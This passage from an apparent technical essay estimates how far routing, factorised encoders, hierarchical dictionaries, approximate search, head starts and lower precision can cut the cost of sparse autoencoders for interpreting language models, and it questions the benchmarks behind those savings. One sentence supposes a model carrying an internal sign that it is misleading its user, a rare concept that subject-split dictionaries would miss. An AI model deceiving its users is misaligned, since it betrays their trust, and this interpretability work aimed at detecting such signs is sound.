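A factorised encoder still gives every latent a score, but it builds the scores from a smaller number of shared parts. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* divides the latents into groups called heads. Each head has p "base" units and q "extension" units, and every pair of one base and one extension forms a latent. The latent's score is the square root of the product of the two units' scores if both are positive, and zero otherwise. The encoder computes p + q full-width scores to get p × q latents, so it saves a factor of

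$$\frac{pq}{p+q}$$

A base unit can respond to several unrelated things. One responded to comparisons ending in "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas, and each of three extensions narrowed it to one of these. On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the method cut encoder compute by more than 40% and reduced explained variance by less than 1%.

A 40% cut is only a 1.7-fold reduction. A 75-fold reduction would require about 150 base units and 150 extensions per head, which together would define 22,500 latents. The tests used at most eight base units per head. The decoder also keeps a separate column for every latent, so factorising the encoder can at most halve the number of weights.

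Hierarchical dictionaries use the fact that many narrow concepts belong to broader ones. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives each top-level latent its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 sublatents, which runs only when the top-level latent is active. For example, one top-level latent represented the Bay Area and had a sublatent for Stanford. Olah describes much the same structure in his argument about coffee shops within San Francisco neighbourhoods.

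Each small dictionary works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions and keeps one active sublatent, so it adds little compute. If the reference dictionary's $2^{30}$ latents were sublatents in groups of 64, the encoder would score only 17 million top-level latents, a 64-fold reduction. The number of weights would fall from 26 trillion to 3.7 trillion.

The measured saving is much smaller. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a hierarchical dictionary with 64 sublatents per top-level latent matched the reconstructions of a flat dictionary that took four times the compute. Since nearly all the compute goes to the top level, each top-level latent's 64 sublatents improved reconstruction about as much as three extra ordinary latents would have. At that ratio, replacing the flat reference dictionary would take $2^{28}$ top-level latents, and the total number of weights would more than double because each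 top-level latent also stores the projections into and out of its subspace. Sublatents may help more with finding narrow concepts than with reducing error, but they would not help find a rare concept that belongs to no broader latent.

*Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a later version in which the sublatents take the full activation as input, and several under the same parent can be active at once. With 262,144 top-level latents, 4,096 sublatents under each and 32 active parents, this design would reduce the reference encoder's compute about 2,700-fold. Like a routed dictionary, it would still have to store every sublatent at full width.

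| Method | Subject model | Latents tested | Saving in compute | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, 128 experts | GPT-2 small | 24,576 | up to 128-fold per token | Higher error than a flat dictionary of equal size |
| Switch, 8 or 64 experts | GPT-2 small | Various sizes | About 10-fold | Often the same error as a flat dictionary |
| Several experts per token | GPT-2 | 24,576 | About 32-fold per token | 37–43% lower error than the next-best method at equal compute |
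| Factorised encoder | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384–65,536 | 1.7-fold in the encoder | Under 1% less variance explained |
| Hierarchical | Gemma 2 2B | 64 sublatents per top-level latent | 4-fold | Same reconstruction as a flat dictionary |

### Searching for the active latents

Another option is to keep the dictionary flat and search for the highest-scoring latents without computing every score exactly. The paper on Switch dictionaries lists earlier work of this kind, including SLIDE, which evaluates only part of a wide layer for each input. The paper's own experiments use a learned router instead.

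A rough calculation suggests that such a search could cut compute about 12-fold while missing about 4% of the active latents. If 32 unrelated features are active at equal strength, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with the activation, while an unrelated latent's similarity is typically about 0.009. This gap is large enough for an approximate score to rule out most latents. Using a random projection to compress the activation and every encoder row from 12,288 components to 1,024 adds an error of about 0.03 to each similarity. Keeping only latents that score above 0.12 then leaves about 120,000 out of a billion to score exactly.

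However, the features in a real activation vary in strength, and the same search would miss more than four-fifths of those half as strong as the rest. A looser threshold would catch more of them but also let through far more candidates. Approximate search therefore looks useful, but it falls well short of a 75-fold reduction unless the latents are also organised into groups.

### Training on less text

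Cutting the tokens 75-fold would leave only eight examples of the rarest features, so the dictionary would need either a better initialization or a way to learn much more from each example.

Google DeepMind started the dictionaries for its chat-tuned Gemma 3 models from those for the base models and continued training them on conversations, with prompts from public datasets and replies from the Gemma models themselves. The team reports that this sped up convergence but doesn't say by how much. It also started a multi-layer dictionary from single-layer ones. At the end of training, the latents' directions were still fairly similar to their starting values, so the single-layer dictionaries had been good approximations.

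In the reference case, each layer's dictionary could start from its neighbour's. If the first were trained on the full 600 billion tokens and each of the other 99 on a tenth as many, total compute would fall about ninefold. A tenth of the tokens would contain only 60 examples of the rarest features, but that might be enough to adjust a latent that already points in nearly the right direction. The reduction could never exceed 100-fold, because the first dictionary would still need full training. Starting from a smaller dictionary at the same layer would help less, because it has no latents for the rare concepts that the larger one is meant to capture.

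Gradients could provide more information per example. They measure how much a small change in each component of an activation would affect the model's output. In April 2024, Anthropic proposed "attribution SAEs", which would use this information in training, as an open problem. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea, using gradients to help choose which latents are active. At a given sparsity, the reconstructions preserved the model's performance better, and the latents were on average more effective at steering the model. These improvements in quality don't translate directly into a smaller token budget.

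Computing gradients takes a backward pass as well as a forward one, which would raise the subject model's compute from 1.5% to about 3% of pretraining. That is still much less than the flat dictionaries would need. But a feature with 600 examples would add only 600 gradients to its 600 activations, so the gradients would have to be far more informative than the activations to bring a saving close to 75-fold.

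*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeFOND, a method that addresses the slow learning of rare features. BeFOND finds the active latents without a separate encoder, over repeated rounds in which latents that explain the same part of the activation compete. It also rescales the updates, which can compensate for a feature's rarity. On synthetic data it detected rare features better than the autoencoders it was compared with, and it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the autoencoders largely levelled off. If this carried over to language models, it could reduce the token budget. However, each round would probably involve comparing the remaining error with the whole dictionary, so extra operations per token would offset some of the saving.

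### Choosing the text

It is hard to save tokens by selecting text that is rich in rare concepts when the goal is to cover all of them at once. Suppose again that the nth most common concept appears once in every n tokens. Together, the concepts ranked between 100 million and a billion then appear about 2.3 times per token. Nearly every passage contains some of them, so rare concepts in general are not concentrated in any small subset of the text.

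Selection works much better for a single subject. If virology made up a thousandth of the pretraining text, a virology concept that appears once in a billion tokens overall would appear about once in a million tokens of virology text. A dictionary of about a million latents trained on that text would then have an even chance of including the concept, provided that inclusion depends on frequency in the dictionary's own training text. Templeton and colleagues couldn't establish whether it does.

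Under the $n^{0.65}$ law, this dictionary would need about 6.6 billion tokens, roughly half the virology text in the reference model's pretraining data. Training one at every layer would take 0.08% of pretraining compute. This easily meets both targets for an investigation limited to one field, such as checking whether a model has dangerous knowledge of viruses.

A thousand such dictionaries could divide all the pretraining text among them. Together they would have a billion latents per layer and take about 0.8 times the pretraining compute, or almost exactly 1.0 times with the forward passes included. They would in effect be a routed dictionary in which people assign the text to experts by subject. They would reduce compute about 90-fold instead of a thousandfold because they use 11 times as many tokens in total.

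Domain dictionaries miss rare concepts that cut across subjects. If a model's internal sign that it is misleading the user appears once in a billion tokens of every kind of text, separating the text by subject doesn't make the sign more common, and all thousand dictionaries would probably miss it. This is a serious loss for safety work, where the worrying concept may have nothing to do with the topic of conversation. Each dictionary would also use many of its latents on grammar, punctuation and other common features that the others had learned too.

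### Memory, precision and cheaper chips

Storing numbers in fewer bits reduces memory, which matters more once routing has removed most of the arithmetic. If the code keeps one 16-bit copy of each weight, uses Adafactor's compact statistics instead of full optimiser averages, and stores only the current gradient, it needs about 2 bytes per weight instead of 16. The total would be about 53 terabytes, which would fit on about 275 accelerators instead of 2,200.

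Training one layer of a flat dictionary on 275 accelerators would take nearly two years, so the memory reduction alone would be of little use. With 1,024 experts, training would take about three days on the same accelerators.

The encoder's scoring should tolerate even lower precision. An 8-bit format with three bits for the fraction typically rounds each weight by 2 or 3%. These errors mostly cancel over 12,288 components, shifting a cosine similarity by about 0.0002, compared with a typical value of 0.18 for an active latent. Weight updates are more sensitive to rounding. Rounding in bfloat16 would erase any change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight, which is a risk because large dictionaries need small learning rates. Randomised rounding would avoid this, but its noise might matter most for latents that get only a few hundred useful updates.

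Low precision also makes processors faster, but it doesn't change the number of operations, so it doesn't affect the cost ratio. Cheaper chips don't affect it either. If pretraining costs \$50 million, dictionaries that take 75 times the compute cost \$3.75 billion. If the price of computation then falls tenfold, pretraining costs \$5 million and the dictionaries cost \$375 million. Many more organisations could afford the dictionaries, but the ratio would still be 75 to 1. It would change only if the new hardware suited one job better than the other. For instance, chips with more memory for the same speed would help a routed dictionary more than they would help pretraining.

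### Combining the savings

Since the cost ratio is a product, savings in operations, tokens and layers multiply, at least in theory. Savings of the same kind often don't multiply, because they overlap. For example, routing, hierarchy and approximate search all skip irrelevant latents, so once one of them has been applied, the others have fewer left to skip.

A factorised encoder instead reduces the compute needed for each remaining score. The paper that introduced it tested the two methods together on Gemma 2 2B by putting factorised encoders inside the eight experts of a Switch dictionary. The combined dictionary matched the ordinary Switch dictionary in most configurations and beat it in some, so the two savings multiplied. But the paper's dictionaries had at most 65,536 latents, and the reference dictionary has 16,000 times as many.

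In comparisons at roughly equal quality, routing reduces compute about 10-fold and factorising about 1.7-fold. Together they would lower the ratio of dictionary compute to pretraining compute from 75 to about 4.5. For a model with a billion distinct features, including the estimates of how many layers features last lowers the ratio further, to between 0.09 and 2.5. The low end is about a tenth of pretraining compute (0.105 with the forward passes), but only if the savings from three sets of small experiments all hold at a billion latents and don't interfere with one another.

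Combining routing with a head start could easily make rare features harder to learn. If routing divides a feature's 600 examples among four experts and the head start cuts the token budget to a tenth, each expert's copy of the feature gets about 15 examples. Compute still falls, but the dictionary may no longer learn the rare concepts that justified its size.

The tests that showed savings in operations all used far fewer latents than OpenAI's 16 million, on models of at most about 2 billion parameters. The Switch results are somewhat encouraging because the gap in quality between routed and flat dictionaries of equal size narrowed as both grew, and the paper suggests the gap might become imperceptible in large runs. But going from 128 experts to 1,024, and from tens of thousands of latents to a billion, is a very long extrapolation.

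### Whether the quality comparisons can be trusted

Each of these savings depends on a judgement that the cheaper dictionary is about as good as the expensive one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for dictionary quality, and found that two of them shouldn't be used. Both measures delete latents and check the effect on a classifier. At some settings their scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one.

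The remaining measures were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin scored one 65,000-latent Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds and calculated how large a difference between two single scores must be to be meaningful. This threshold was 0.035 for a test that uses the best latent to classify text from five datasets, and 0.004 for a version with 113 datasets. It was 0.016 for automated tests of how well a label predicts when its latent fires.

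Random variation in training makes close comparisons even harder. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were basic reconstruction measures. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three repeats.

The audit weakens the claims about reconstruction least, and these underlie the 10-fold, 4-fold and 1.7-fold savings. Claims that the latents these methods produce are equally or more interpretable are less secure. For example, the Switch paper found interpretability similar to that of flat dictionaries at equal compute, but noise could have hidden a small difference. The audit does not cover some of the other evidence, such as tests of whether a narrow latent sometimes activates in place of a broader one.

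Reconstruction error can be measured reliably, but it mostly reflects common features, so a routed dictionary could lose most of the rarest ones and still appear to match a flat one. The classification tests mostly cover properties common enough to have labelled datasets. A better check would be to repeat Templeton and colleagues' experiment on concept frequency with a routed dictionary. If the routed dictionary needed the same number of live latents as a flat one to capture equally rare concepts, its saving in compute would be real. If it needed three times as many because of duplicates, the extra latents and the text to train them would reduce that saving by about a factor of six under the $n^{0.65}$ law.
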